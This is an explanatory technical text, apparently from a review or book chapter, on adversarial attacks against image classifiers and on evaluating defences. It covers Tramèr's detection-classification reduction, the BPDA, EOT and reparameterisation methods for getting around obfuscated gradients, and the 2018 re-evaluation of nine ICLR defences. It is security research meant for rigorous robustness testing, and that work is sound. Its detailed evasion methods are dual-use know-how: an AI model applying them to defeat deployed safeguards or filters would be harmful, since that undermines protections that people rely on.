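Combining detectors that have different weaknesses might leave an attacker unable to evade them all. He et al. tested this on CIFAR-10 with three of the ten detectors: the network that takes the image as input, the one that takes inner-layer activations, and the density detector. The combined system rejected an image if any of the three did. He et al. attacked it using the merged function G, with D(x) set to the largest of the three detectors' outputs.

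The average L2 distance rose from 0.11 without detectors to 0.18 with all three. The gain was small partly because adversarial examples transfer between detectors as they do between classifiers. Examples made to evade only the image network also evaded the density detector 96% of the time and the inner-layer network 43% of the time. Examples made for the density detector evaded the other two less often, 21% and 18% of the time.

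### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

These attacks defeated particular detectors, but Tramèr (2021) gave a more general reason to doubt that a better one was possible. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* proved that a robust detector for a budget of ε can be turned into an equally robust classifier for a budget of ε/2.

In the proof, a "detector" is a classifier that may also reject images. It is robust for an image x if it labels x itself correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects it. The new classifier handles an incoming image x′ as follows:

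1. Run the detector on x′. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x′, search all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and use its label.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose an attacker changes x by at most ε/2 to produce x′. The search will always find an image that the detector accepts, because the detector accepts x, which lies within ε/2 of x′. If the search finds a different image, that image is at most ε/2 from x′ and therefore at most ε from x. A robust detector either rejects an image within that distance of x or labels it correctly, so the label the search returns must be correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

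Conversely, given a classifier that is robust up to ε/2, one can build a detector that rejects an image whenever the classifier gives a different label to some other image within ε/2 of it. Suppose this detector accepted a wrongly labelled image at distance ε from an unaltered image x. The classifier would then give the same wrong label to the point halfway between them. But that point is ε/2 from x, where the classifier is always right. The detector may also reject unaltered images, so its clean accuracy may be no higher than the classifier's robust accuracy.

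The search in the second step is far too slow to run with a neural network, so the proof doesn't provide a usable classifier. Tramèr proposed using the proof to check published claims. For example, a claim that a CIFAR-10 detector has 90% robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 8/255 implies that a slow classifier exists with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. At the time, the best classifier trained without additional data had about 79% at 4/255.

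He applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 implied a classifier much better than the best one known. Where a paper gave no combined figure, he estimated it by subtracting the detector's false positives, its missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary errors from 100%. The table shows some of the results.

| Detector | Dataset and budget | Claimed robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the budget |
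|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 of 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST, L∞ of 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 of 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L∞ of 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

The last detector is one of the two whose claims were not suspicious by this measure. A high figure for one of the others doesn't prove that the claim is false, but it means that either the detector implied an unrecognised breakthrough in classification or its performance was overestimated. Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks. Adaptive testing did not always prevent overestimates. A 2021 detector had a claimed score of 74% on MNIST at an L2 budget of 8.9, which is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace the image with one of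 another digit.

The argument depends on how surprising a slow but very robust classifier would be. If extra computation during classification could make a classifier much more robust, a detector might imply that such a classifier exists and still be credible. Tramèr thought extra computation was unlikely to help that much, because the evidence suggested that robust classifiers were limited by training data rather than computation, and his construction needs no more data than the detector did. He acknowledged that nobody knew for certain.

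Results for certified defences, whose robustness is proven, closely match the predicted factor of two. One certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. Detection may therefore be useful, since it can cover a perturbation budget twice as large. A practical detector could also do quickly what a detector built from a classifier can do only through an enormous search.

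Tramèr left open whether a fast version of the reduction exists, though he thought this method was unlikely to produce one. The proof also requires a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. The usual measure for adversarial patches, which counts the altered pixels in one connected area, does not satisfy it, so the result does not cover patch detectors.

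## Obfuscated gradients and three ways to attack around them

Defensive distillation and the rounding filter in feature squeezing both left the standard attacks without a usable gradient, an effect that *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* named gradient masking. Both defences failed when attackers found another way to choose a direction. One of that paper's examples is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes which training image is most similar, so there is no gradient to follow. But adversarial examples made for a smoothed version of the classifier often fool the original.

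In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) counts a gradient as useless if it is zero, is too noisy or points the wrong way. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that an ImageNet network trained on one-step attacks had learned to mask its gradients. They were longer on average than an ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10) but a poor guide to where the loss was high.

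Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from the way a defence is built, rather than from something the network learned. They distinguish three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. The defence may contain an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or the arithmetic may break down, as it did with distillation. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes networks for reading ballots that were often so confident that their two outputs were exactly 1 and 0, and the computed gradients were zero.
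- Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices while classifying. A gradient computed for one random choice may be wrong for the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients usually come from defences that run a network many times in a loop, each time on the previous output. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, multiplies the slopes of all these steps together. If each of 200 steps has a slope of 0.9, the product is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, and if each has a slope of 1.1, it is about 190 million.

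Athalye and colleagues used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to get around shattered gradients, expectation over transformation (EOT) for stochastic gradients, and a change of variables (reparameterisation) for gradients that vanish or explode in long loops.

### BPDA with the identity as a substitute

Many defences put a preprocessor g in front of an ordinary classifier f, so the defended classifier is f(g(x)). Backpropagation computes the output from the image in a forward pass, then multiplies the slopes of the layers in reverse order in a backward pass. If g has a slope of zero or no slope at all, the backward pass can't carry a useful gradient through g to the image.

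However, a preprocessor that changed images drastically would ruin clean accuracy, so designers usually make g(x) ≈ x. The attacker can exploit this by pretending, on the backward pass only, that g is the identity function, whose slope is 1:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ f(u), evaluated at u = g(x)

The attacker runs the preprocessor, computes the classifier's gradient at the processed image, and uses that gradient to update the unprocessed image. Machine-learning researchers already used this trick, called the straight-through estimator, to train networks that contain operations without gradients.

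Suppose a preprocessor rounds each of an image's two values to the nearest quarter, giving u₁ and u₂, and the correct class leads the only other class by 2u₁ − 3u₂ logits. The original image, (0.66, 0.33), rounds to (0.75, 0.25), so the correct class leads by 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75.

Rounding makes the true gradient zero, so neither FGSM nor PGD would move from this point. With the identity substitute, the gradient of the cross-entropy is about (−0.64, 0.96). Its signs mean the attacker should lower the first value and raise the second. The table shows PGD starting from the original image, with an L∞ budget of 0.06 and a step of 0.02.

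| Step | Image | After rounding | Lead of the correct class | Loss | Gradient with the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66, 0.33 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.39 | −0.64, 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.64, 0.35 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.39 | −0.64, 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.62, 0.37 | 0.50, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.58 | −0.88, 1.31 |
| 3 | 0.60, 0.39 | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.97 | not needed |

After the first step, both values still round as before, but they are closer to the next rounding threshold. The first value crosses its threshold at the second step and the second value at the third, and the classifier then gives the wrong label. The true gradient is zero in every row.

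### Why the substitute stays out of the forward pass

Attacking f alone, without the preprocessor, would be simpler but would test the wrong classifier. Without rounding, the correct class still leads by 2 × 0.60 − 3 × 0.39 = 0.03 on the final image, so the attacker would count a successful example as a failure. The attacker could also count a failure as a success. The image (0.50, 0.35) fools the classifier without rounding, with a lead of −0.05, but with rounding the lead is 0.25 and the attack fails.

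Running the real preprocessor forwards avoids both mistakes, because the attacker checks the label that the defended classifier gives. The gradient is also computed at the image that f receives, which matters because a neural network's gradient varies with its input. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute in both passes was completely ineffective against one defence and many times less effective against another.

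### The general form of BPDA

The troublesome operation may be in the middle of the network, and its output may look nothing like its input. Call this layer L, with A for everything before it and B for everything after it, so that the network is B(L(A(x))). If each part has a single number as its input and output, the chain rule gives the slope as

B′(L(A(x))) · L′(A(x)) · A′(x)

BPDA replaces only L′ with S′, the slope of a differentiable function S that approximates L. The arguments in the brackets still come from the real forward pass.

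Suppose L outputs 1 for inputs above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A suitable S is the smooth curve 1/(1 + exp(−10(u − 0.5))), which has a slope of 2.5 at the threshold and about 1.05 at u = 0.3. The attacker uses the slope of S to choose which way to push the input, and the real L to check whether the push has worked. The approximate gradients are slightly wrong at each step, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. Attackers can also use BPDA on a layer that has a gradient, if a substitute gives a more useful one.

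### How well the substitutes work

The identity substitute settled a small dispute about CLEVER, a score that estimates how far an image is from its nearest adversarial example. CLEVER samples gradients at random points around the image and divides the correct class's lead by the largest gradient sampled. Goodfellow pointed out that a staircase function with 255 steps between 0 and 1 barely affects a classifier but makes almost every sampled gradient zero, so even a fragile network would score as highly robust. Replacing the jumps with very short ramps makes the function continuous, but random samples would still almost always miss the ramps.

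Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, responded by computing the score with the identity substitute. They tested an ImageNet network with two gradient-masking filters, one that cut each colour value from 8 bits to 3 and one that applied JPEG compression. With the runner-up class as the target, the average score was 0.142 without a filter, 0.102 with fewer bits and 0.115 with JPEG. Neither filter made the network look more robust once the substitute had replaced the zero gradients.

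A more elaborate substitute can make the attack weaker than the identity does. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) re-examined BaRT, a defence that applies a random series of image transformations. BaRT's inventors had trained a small neural network to imitate most of the transformations for use in BPDA. The 2022 paper rebuilt the defence on ten ImageNet classes and attacked it with an L∞ budget of 16/255. The table shows accuracy under attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

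| Gradient used | Nearly all transformations | Only those with a gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Learned imitations | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where one exists, learned imitation elsewhere | 25.2% | not applicable |
| Exact | not available | 26.1% |

The imitating networks could move information only about ten pixels, so they could not reproduce a transformation such as cropping, which shifts pixels much farther across a 224 by 224 image. They were also trained on unaltered images, but during the attack they received images that other transformations had already changed. In a chain of transformations, one bad imitation can ruin the whole gradient. A failed BPDA attack may therefore mean only that the attacker picked a poor substitute.

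### Expectation over transformation

Now suppose the defence draws a random transformation t, such as a rescaling or added noise, each time it classifies an image. An attacker who computes the gradient for one draw is attacking a classifier that will probably never appear again. The attacker should instead raise the average loss over all the draws, and the gradient of that average follows from a simple identity:

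∇ₓ E[loss(f(t(x)), y)] = E[∇ₓ loss(f(t(x)), y)]

E stands for the average over the distribution of t. The two sides are equal because the average is a weighted sum whose weights do not depend on x, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. The attacker can't usually compute the average exactly, but can estimate it from k random draws:

(1/k) · [∇ₓ loss(f(t₁(x)), y) + … + ∇ₓ loss(f(tₖ(x)), y)]

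At each iteration, the attacker draws new transformations, averages the gradients computed through them and takes an ordinary PGD step. If the transformations also lack gradients, the attacker uses BPDA for each draw and averages the results. The same method works when the randomness is inside the network.

Averaging matters most when the noise is larger than the signal. Suppose one entry of the gradient is normally distributed across draws, with mean 0.02 and standard deviation 0.1. A single draw has the right sign only 58% of the time. An average of 25 draws has the right sign 84% of the time, and an average of 100 draws 98% of the time.

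Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, originally developed EOT to make adversarial examples that survive changes in viewpoint or lighting. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures and tested each altered picture under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, rescaling, noise and similar changes. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time. They also 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface, which the classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

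As with MagNet's autoencoders, a perturbation that works for a moderate number of random draws often works for the rest. Carlini and colleagues suggest first fixing the randomness to one value and checking that the attack succeeds. If it still fails, randomness isn't the cause and the attack probably has a bug.

Testing a random defence with EOT can still make it look much stronger than it is. Sitawarin and colleagues built their own version of the random-transformation defence, using only transformations with exact gradients, and tuned it for robustness. On the ten ImageNet classes, a standard EOT attack reduced its accuracy to 70.8%, while an attack with a different loss and a better optimiser reduced it to 6.3%. On CIFAR-10, the gap was smaller, with accuracies of 33.8% and 29.9%. They attributed the stronger attack's success to lower gradient variance, which an attacker can achieve without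 sampling more transformations.

### Reparameterisation

A preprocessor with a long loop may have a correct gradient that is nevertheless far too small or too large to use. The attacker can avoid the loop by searching only among images that it leaves unchanged. This requires a differentiable function h that produces such images from some other variable z:

x′ = h(z), with g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z

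The defended classifier's output on x′ is then f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)), so the attacker can compute gradients through f and h without differentiating the preprocessor g.

For instance, suppose a defence runs a loop of hundreds of small steps that moves a two-pixel image to the nearest image whose pixels are equal. The function h(z) = (z, z) produces only images with equal pixels, so the loop does not change them. If the original image is (0.56, 0.50) and the classifier changes its answer when both pixels are below 0.48, the attacker can choose z = 0.47, which gives the image (0.47, 0.47). The perturbation is (−0.09, −0.03), and the attacker never has to differentiate the loop.

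Real defences of this type replace an image with a similar one from a generator G, a network trained to produce natural-looking images from lists of random numbers. In that case h is the generator itself, and for an L2 attack the attacker looks for the z that minimises

‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · loss(G(z), t),

where t is a wrong label. This is the Carlini–Wagner objective with a new variable, just as their own attack used tanh to keep image values between 0 and 1. Each gradient passes through the generator once instead of through every step of the loop.

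The method depends on the preprocessor leaving h(z) unchanged. A loop that only approximates the nearest generated image may alter h(z), which can undo the attack. Athalye and colleagues had this problem with Defense-GAN and had to use BPDA instead.

### Five warning signs

An attacker can use these remedies only after noticing that the gradients are bad. Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms, each of which is a result that a working gradient attack should not produce:

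1. One-step attacks beat iterative ones. An iterative attack has the same budget as FGSM and can correct its course after every step, so it should do at least as well. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck at a point where the loss is only locally high. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss after each step and trying a smaller step size if it doesn't improve steadily.
2. Black-box attacks beat white-box ones. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so a worse result suggests that the additional information, mainly the gradient, is misleading. Carlini and colleagues advise making the comparison for each image separately, because very few images should fall only to the attack without gradients.
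3. Attacks with no limit on the perturbation succeed less than 100% of the time. Such an attacker could simply swap the image for one of another class. Even an L∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same plain grey, and no classifier can do better than guess on that.
4. Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks do not. Random search means trying perhaps 100,000 random points within the budget. It uses no knowledge of the network, so it should not succeed where a gradient attack has failed.
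5. A larger budget does not make the attack more successful. Every perturbation allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one. On one ballot-reading network, *Busting the Paper Ballot* found that the success of an automated version of PGD did not rise steadily with the budget.

The second test is limited because gradient-free attacks have weaknesses too. Carlini and colleagues note that those available in 2019 did badly against randomised models. A randomised defence can therefore defeat both the gradient-free and white-box attacks, with the white-box attack still succeeding more often.

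Many papers on new defences check each item on the list and report the results. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) reported 76.81% accuracy under one step of PGD and 44.83% under 40 steps. Accuracy was 70.13% on adversarial examples transferred from another network and zero under an attack with a very large budget. Testing 100,000 random points around each image that had survived PGD revealed no adversarial examples. Raising the budget from 8/255 to 64/255 lowered accuracy from 44.83% to 8.12%. The paper took these results as proof that its method does not mask gradients.

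That conclusion does not follow from the list. Any of the five symptoms shows that something is wrong with the attack, but a defence can have unsound gradients without showing any of them. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might not cover every case.

### A defence that passed all five tests

*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) offered *Parametric Noise Injection* (2018) as a counterexample. This defence adds random noise to a network's weights or to the outputs of its layers. The network learns the strength of the noise during training, which includes adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, the 2018 paper reported 45.9% accuracy under PGD for a small network with noisy weights, compared with 39.1% for the same network with adversarial training alone. It also stated that the defence passed all five tests.

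In the original results, when the researchers switched the noise off after training, accuracy under PGD fell to 31.5%, lower than for the network that never had noise. Training with noise had evidently not taught the network to rely on more robust features. While switched on, the noise might have given the network real protection, or it might only have made the attacker's gradients less useful.

To test this, Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with and without the noise. They attacked each network with 10 steps of PGD and five restarts, then repeated the attack on the noisy networks with EOT, averaging each gradient over 25 draws of the noise. The table shows the results for noise with one learned strength per layer.

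| Budget | Noise | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | None | 82.90% | 65.44% | not needed |
| 2/255 | In the weights | 83.16% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| 2/255 | In the layer outputs | 85.06% | 66.74% | 59.04% |
| 4/255 | None | 78.12% | 50.94% | not needed |
| 4/255 | In the weights | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| 4/255 | In the layer outputs | 82.08% | 55.12% | 42.64% |

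The noise seemed to add as much as ten points of robustness under ordinary PGD, but under EOT every noisy network did worse than the one without noise. The same happened with DeiT-S, a different type of network, on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. At a budget of 2/255, noise raised its accuracy under PGD from 42.33% to 44.84%, but EOT with five noise draws per gradient lowered it to 40.60%. In all 16 combinations of network, budget and noise that Popovic and colleagues tried, PGD with EOT brought accuracy below that of the network without noise.

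Adversarial training still gave the noisy networks most of their robustness, but the experiment refutes the claim that the noise added to it. The argument also has a gap, because Popovic and colleagues relied on the original paper for the claim that the defence passes the tests, and that paper used CIFAR-10, not their ImageNet networks. Their own results support only the comparison between one-step and multi-step attacks, in which PGD did better than FGSM every time.

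Such a defence could still pass, because the five tests mostly compare attacks with one another. Noise can weaken one-step and many-step attacks together, a noisy gradient is still better than random search, and a larger budget still helps. The attacks keep their expected order while all of them make the network look more robust than it is. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the list, and concede that even the longer list may miss some cases.

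### Other ways to check an attack

Some researchers inspect the gradient directly. *DRIFT* (2025), a paper on a defence that filters images, compares the computed gradient with the change in loss when the image moves a tiny distance in a random direction. The two agreed closely, and the gradients were neither very small nor very large. This comparison can catch a programming error, but a correct gradient may still not help an attack find an adversarial example. In the rounding example, a tiny movement leaves the loss unchanged and the true gradient is zero, so the two agree perfectly. The check on gradient size would catch that case, but not a loss surface full of small peaks.

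Plotting the loss can reveal such peaks. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) plotted it over a flat slice through the space of images, with one axis pointing towards a known adversarial example, and found a "spiky" surface on which gradient descent was unlikely to succeed. Another check is to replace the gradient with random noise. *Keep It Real* (2025) did this for a defence based on image compression, and the attack worked about as well as before, which suggests that the original gradient carried little information.

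Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a more demanding test, in which the researcher plants an adversarial example and checks whether the attack can find it. For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw random points well inside the budget and others exactly at its edge.
2. Keep all the layers of the defended network except the last, and train a new last layer to separate the inner points from those at the edge.
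3. Discard the image if the new layer can't separate them perfectly. Otherwise, each point at the edge is now an adversarial example for the original image.
4. Run the attack from the original evaluation on this modified network.

The attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. The researcher also tries random search with about as many queries, because a test that random search can pass is too easy to show anything.

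Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, and the original attacks failed it for 11. One attack found an adversarial example only 4% of the time, because a fault in the evaluation code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. With the fault fixed and 75 steps of PGD instead of 20, the attack passed the test every time, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

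Two flawed evaluations still passed. For one, the researchers could not make the test hard enough. In the other, the attack worked, but it pushed images away from the network's predicted label instead of the correct one, so when the network had already misclassified an image, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake.

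## Nine ICLR 2018 defences tested again

Athalye and colleagues used BPDA, EOT and reparameterisation to re-examine defences accepted by the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Three days after the conference announced its papers in January, Athalye put up a web page claiming to have broken seven of the defences, WIRED reported in *AI Has a Hallucination Problem That's Proving Tough to Fix* (2018).

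### How the study chose and tested the defences

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine accepted papers that argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They left out two certified defences and *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, which argued only for black-box security. One of the nine describes a way to characterise adversarial examples but does not propose it as a defence.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested each defence under the threat model set in its own paper, with the same distance metric and perturbation budget. If a paper used MNIST and another dataset, they tested only on the other one. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they attacked the whole test set and counted any wrong label as a success. On ImageNet, they attacked 1,000 random images, aiming for a randomly chosen label for each. The attacks ran for between 100 and 10,000 steps.

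Only four of the nine papers had complete source code available at the time, and the team wrote its own versions of the defences. Carlini (2018) said in a conference talk that the team had first reproduced the papers' claims against the original, weaker attacks, and had shown its results to the defences' authors.

Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The other two used adversarial training, and the team could not reduce the robustness that their papers claimed.

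| Defence | Dataset and budget | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy after the new attack | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 50% | 0% | BPDA |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 80% | 30% | BPDA |
| Input transformations | ImageNet, root-mean-square change 0.005 | Over 60% | 0% | BPDA and EOT |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 76.7%, at about half this budget | 0% (0.1% in a later correction) | EOT (BPDA in the correction) |
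| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, L∞ 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% | EOT |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 46% | 9% | BPDA |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, L2 4.0 | 96% | 55% | BPDA |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | None as a defence | 5% | High-confidence examples |

The study gives an L2 budget of 0.005 for both the input transformations, tested on ImageNet, and Defense-GAN, tested on MNIST, but the two figures use different scales. The ImageNet figure is the root-mean-square change per value. The MNIST figure is the L2 length of the perturbation divided by the 784 pixels, so the more exact value of 0.0051 means a length of 4.0. That is a root-mean-square change of about 0.14, nearly 30 times the ImageNet budget.

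### Thermometer encoding

Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed adversarial examples on networks that behave too much like linear functions. Buckman and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, tried to break that linearity by changing how the network receives each colour value. With l levels, the encoding replaces a value x with l binary digits, and digit k is 1 if x > k/l. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. If an attacker raises the value to 0.69, the digits stay the same, but at 0.71 the seventh switches to 1.

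An encoding that changes in jumps has no useful gradient, so Buckman and colleagues built their own attack, LS-PGA, which works on the encoded digits. Under LS-PGA, a network with the encoding alone kept 50% accuracy. Adding adversarial training with LS-PGA raised accuracy to 79.16%, which they reported as an increase from 50.00% in the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 "under the strongest known white-box attack".

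In their own results, adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network cut accuracy to 67%. This was a warning sign, because the transfer attack did better than the white-box attack despite using less information.

Athalye and colleagues attacked the encoding using BPDA, with this substitute:

τ̂(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

For a value of 0.66, the substitute τ̂ has a slope of 1 at the six levels below that value and 0 at the four above, which is enough to guide the attack. According to the paper, rounding τ̂ down gives back the real encoding, but this must be a slip. Since x − k/l is always below 1, rounding down would turn every digit into 0. Rounding up gives the right digits.

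This attack reduced the network without adversarial training to 1% accuracy at a budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031, no better than a network with no defence. With adversarial training, accuracy was 30%, compared with the 47% the study measured for adversarial training without the encoding. The encoding lowered accuracy because the network had trained against LS-PGA, a comparatively weak attack, and had not learned to resist a stronger one.

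### Input transformations

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested five ways to clean an image before classification:

- Cropping and rescaling takes 30 random crops, enlarges each one and averages the predictions.
- Bit-depth reduction rounds the colour values to 3 bits.
- JPEG compression discards fine detail.
- Total variance minimisation keeps a random half of the pixels and builds the smoothest image that roughly agrees with them.
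- Image quilting rebuilds the picture from 5 by 5 patches, taken from a collection of a million patches of clean images. For each position it picks at random among the ten closest matches, or in some tests takes the closest.

"Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations" presents total variance minimisation and image quilting as its most promising defences. Both are random and hard to differentiate, which the paper describes as an advantage over adversarial training, since an attacker can follow the gradients of an adversarially trained network. In the 2018 study, however, only the two defences with usable gradients survived.

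The original experiments did not test an attacker who knew about the transformations. In the paper's "gray-box" setting, the attacker has the classifier's weights but is unaware of the defence. In the strongest of these tests, the attacker had the network retrained on transformed images, and accuracy with the best transformations was at most about 50%. Guo and colleagues concluded that randomness was "particularly crucial in developing strong defenses", and left attacks designed against the transformations to future work.

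Athalye and colleagues attacked each transformation separately. They averaged gradients over random crops, substituted the identity function for bit-depth reduction and JPEG, and used both methods for total variance minimisation and quilting. Every targeted attack succeeded, and accuracy under the strongest defence fell to 0%. The perturbations were 1% of the image vector's length, the smallest size considered in the paper proposing the defences.

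The drop from over 60% to 0% therefore compares two attackers with very different knowledge. The test of the paper's argument is still fair, because Guo and colleagues set out to find defences that work when the attacker has information about them. They also tried combinations of transformations. The study did not attack these, relying instead on the earlier finding by He and colleagues that a combination is usually not much stronger than its best part.

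### Stochastic activation pruning

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, put the randomness inside the network. Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) switches off some units in each layer at random and is more likely to keep those with large outputs. If a layer's outputs are h₁ to hₘ, SAP makes r random draws, with replacement, and picks unit j each time with probability

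pⱼ = |hⱼ| / (|h₁| + … + |hₘ|).

Stochastic activation pruning randomly draws units from a layer r times with replacement, picking unit j with probability pⱼ, which is proportional to the size of its output. It keeps every unit drawn at least once, which happens with probability qⱼ = 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ, and divides that unit's output by qⱼ so that its average stays the same. For example, with outputs of 6, 3, 1 and 0 and four draws, the first unit is kept 97% of the time, the second 76% and the third 34%. When the third is kept, its output rises from 1 to about 2.9.

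On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 4/255, a multi-step attack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 31.0%. With SAP, accuracy was 76.7% when the attacker computed gradients through the pruned network, but only 50.8% when the attacker created adversarial examples on the ordinary network and transferred them. Dhillon and colleagues reported both figures and explained that direct attacks on SAP were noisier and needed more computation. The attack used steps of 1/255, so it took only four steps, with ten random draws per gradient.

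Athalye and colleagues wrote that the SAP paper had tested only one-step attacks, but its published version includes multi-step attacks. Their own attack averaged ten draws per gradient, as the SAP paper's did, but ran for far longer. They reported that it reduced accuracy to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

That result rested on a mistake. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), one author from each paper, corrected it in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*. The original defence averages its predictions over many runs of the network, but the 2018 team left this step out. To get back to the published clean accuracy of about 83%, they doubled the number of draws per layer. Fewer units switch off when there are more draws, so they attacked a weakened version of SAP.

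Against the correct version of SAP, the 2018 attack reached its target label less than half of the time, even after more than 10,000 steps. Examples transferred from the undefended network reached their target label 70% of the time, which suggested a better attack. Dhillon and Carlini ran SAP as normal on the forward pass and left out the pruning on the backward pass, a new use of BPDA. This reduced accuracy to 0.1% at a budget of 0.031.

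The verdict on SAP was therefore right, but the first evidence for it was wrong. In the erratum, Carlini takes sole responsibility for the error and writes that the need for a different setting should have alerted him to it. The mistake was discovered only because both teams had released their code. The same problem could in principle affect the other defences that the 2018 team rebuilt, although no comparable correction was found for them.

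### Random resizing and padding

In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) enlarged each 299 by 299 image to a random size of up to 330 by 330 and placed it at a random position on a black 331 by 331 background. This gives 12,528 possible versions of each image. Combined with an adversarially trained network, the method came second among 107 defences in a 2017 competition.

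The paper's strongest attacker looked for a perturbation that worked on 21 fixed versions at once. The table gives accuracy for the Inception-v3 classifier on images it originally labelled correctly.

| Attack | Accuracy on the 21 fixed versions | Accuracy on random versions |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, budget 10/255 | 30.4% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 0.6% | 81.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.6% | 62.9% |

DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, the two iterative attacks, almost always succeeded on the 21 versions of the defence used to compute their perturbations and usually failed on others, because the perturbations had overfitted to those 21. FGSM succeeded more often against the real defence, but the results are only roughly comparable because the other two attacks search for small L2 perturbations and do not use the whole of a fixed budget.

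Xie and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker who considered all 12,528 versions would be stronger, but called this "computationally impossible" and said such an attack "may not even converge". EOT instead draws a few new versions at every step, so over a long run the perturbation has to work on the whole distribution. With a budget of 0.031, smaller than the 10/255 behind the 32.8% figure, Athalye and colleagues reached their target label every time and reduced accuracy to 0.0%. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on ten out of ten random versions.

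They also objected in principle to defences that rely on the attacker running out of time, arguing that a defence is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one. They reported a result only for randomisation on its own, not for its combination with adversarial training, which had scored 86.1% against the Carlini–Wagner attack in the original tests.

### PixelDefend

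PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both try to replace a suspicious image with a similar, more natural one. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) found in *PixelDefend* that a model of the training images assigns low probability to most adversarial examples. Their defence uses such a model, a PixelCNN, to make an image more probable. It greedily chooses likely pixel values within a set distance of the input, then passes the result to an unmodified classifier.

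The PixelDefend paper claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. According to Athalye and colleagues, it dismissed attacks through the whole system because they would take too much computation and the gradients would vanish over so many steps. BPDA avoids differentiating through those steps, and it reduced accuracy to 9%. When the team added PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network, the network became no more robust.

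The retest used a purifier adapted from PixelCNN++, a later version of the original model, because a trained copy was available. This change could have affected the figures somewhat, but it seems unlikely to explain a fall from 46% to 9%.

### Defense-GAN

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) uses a generator trained only on ordinary images. To classify an image x, the defence runs gradient descent from several random vectors to look for the vector z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖₂², where G(z) is the generated image. The classifier then receives G(z) instead of x. If the generator can produce only natural images, the perturbation should disappear.

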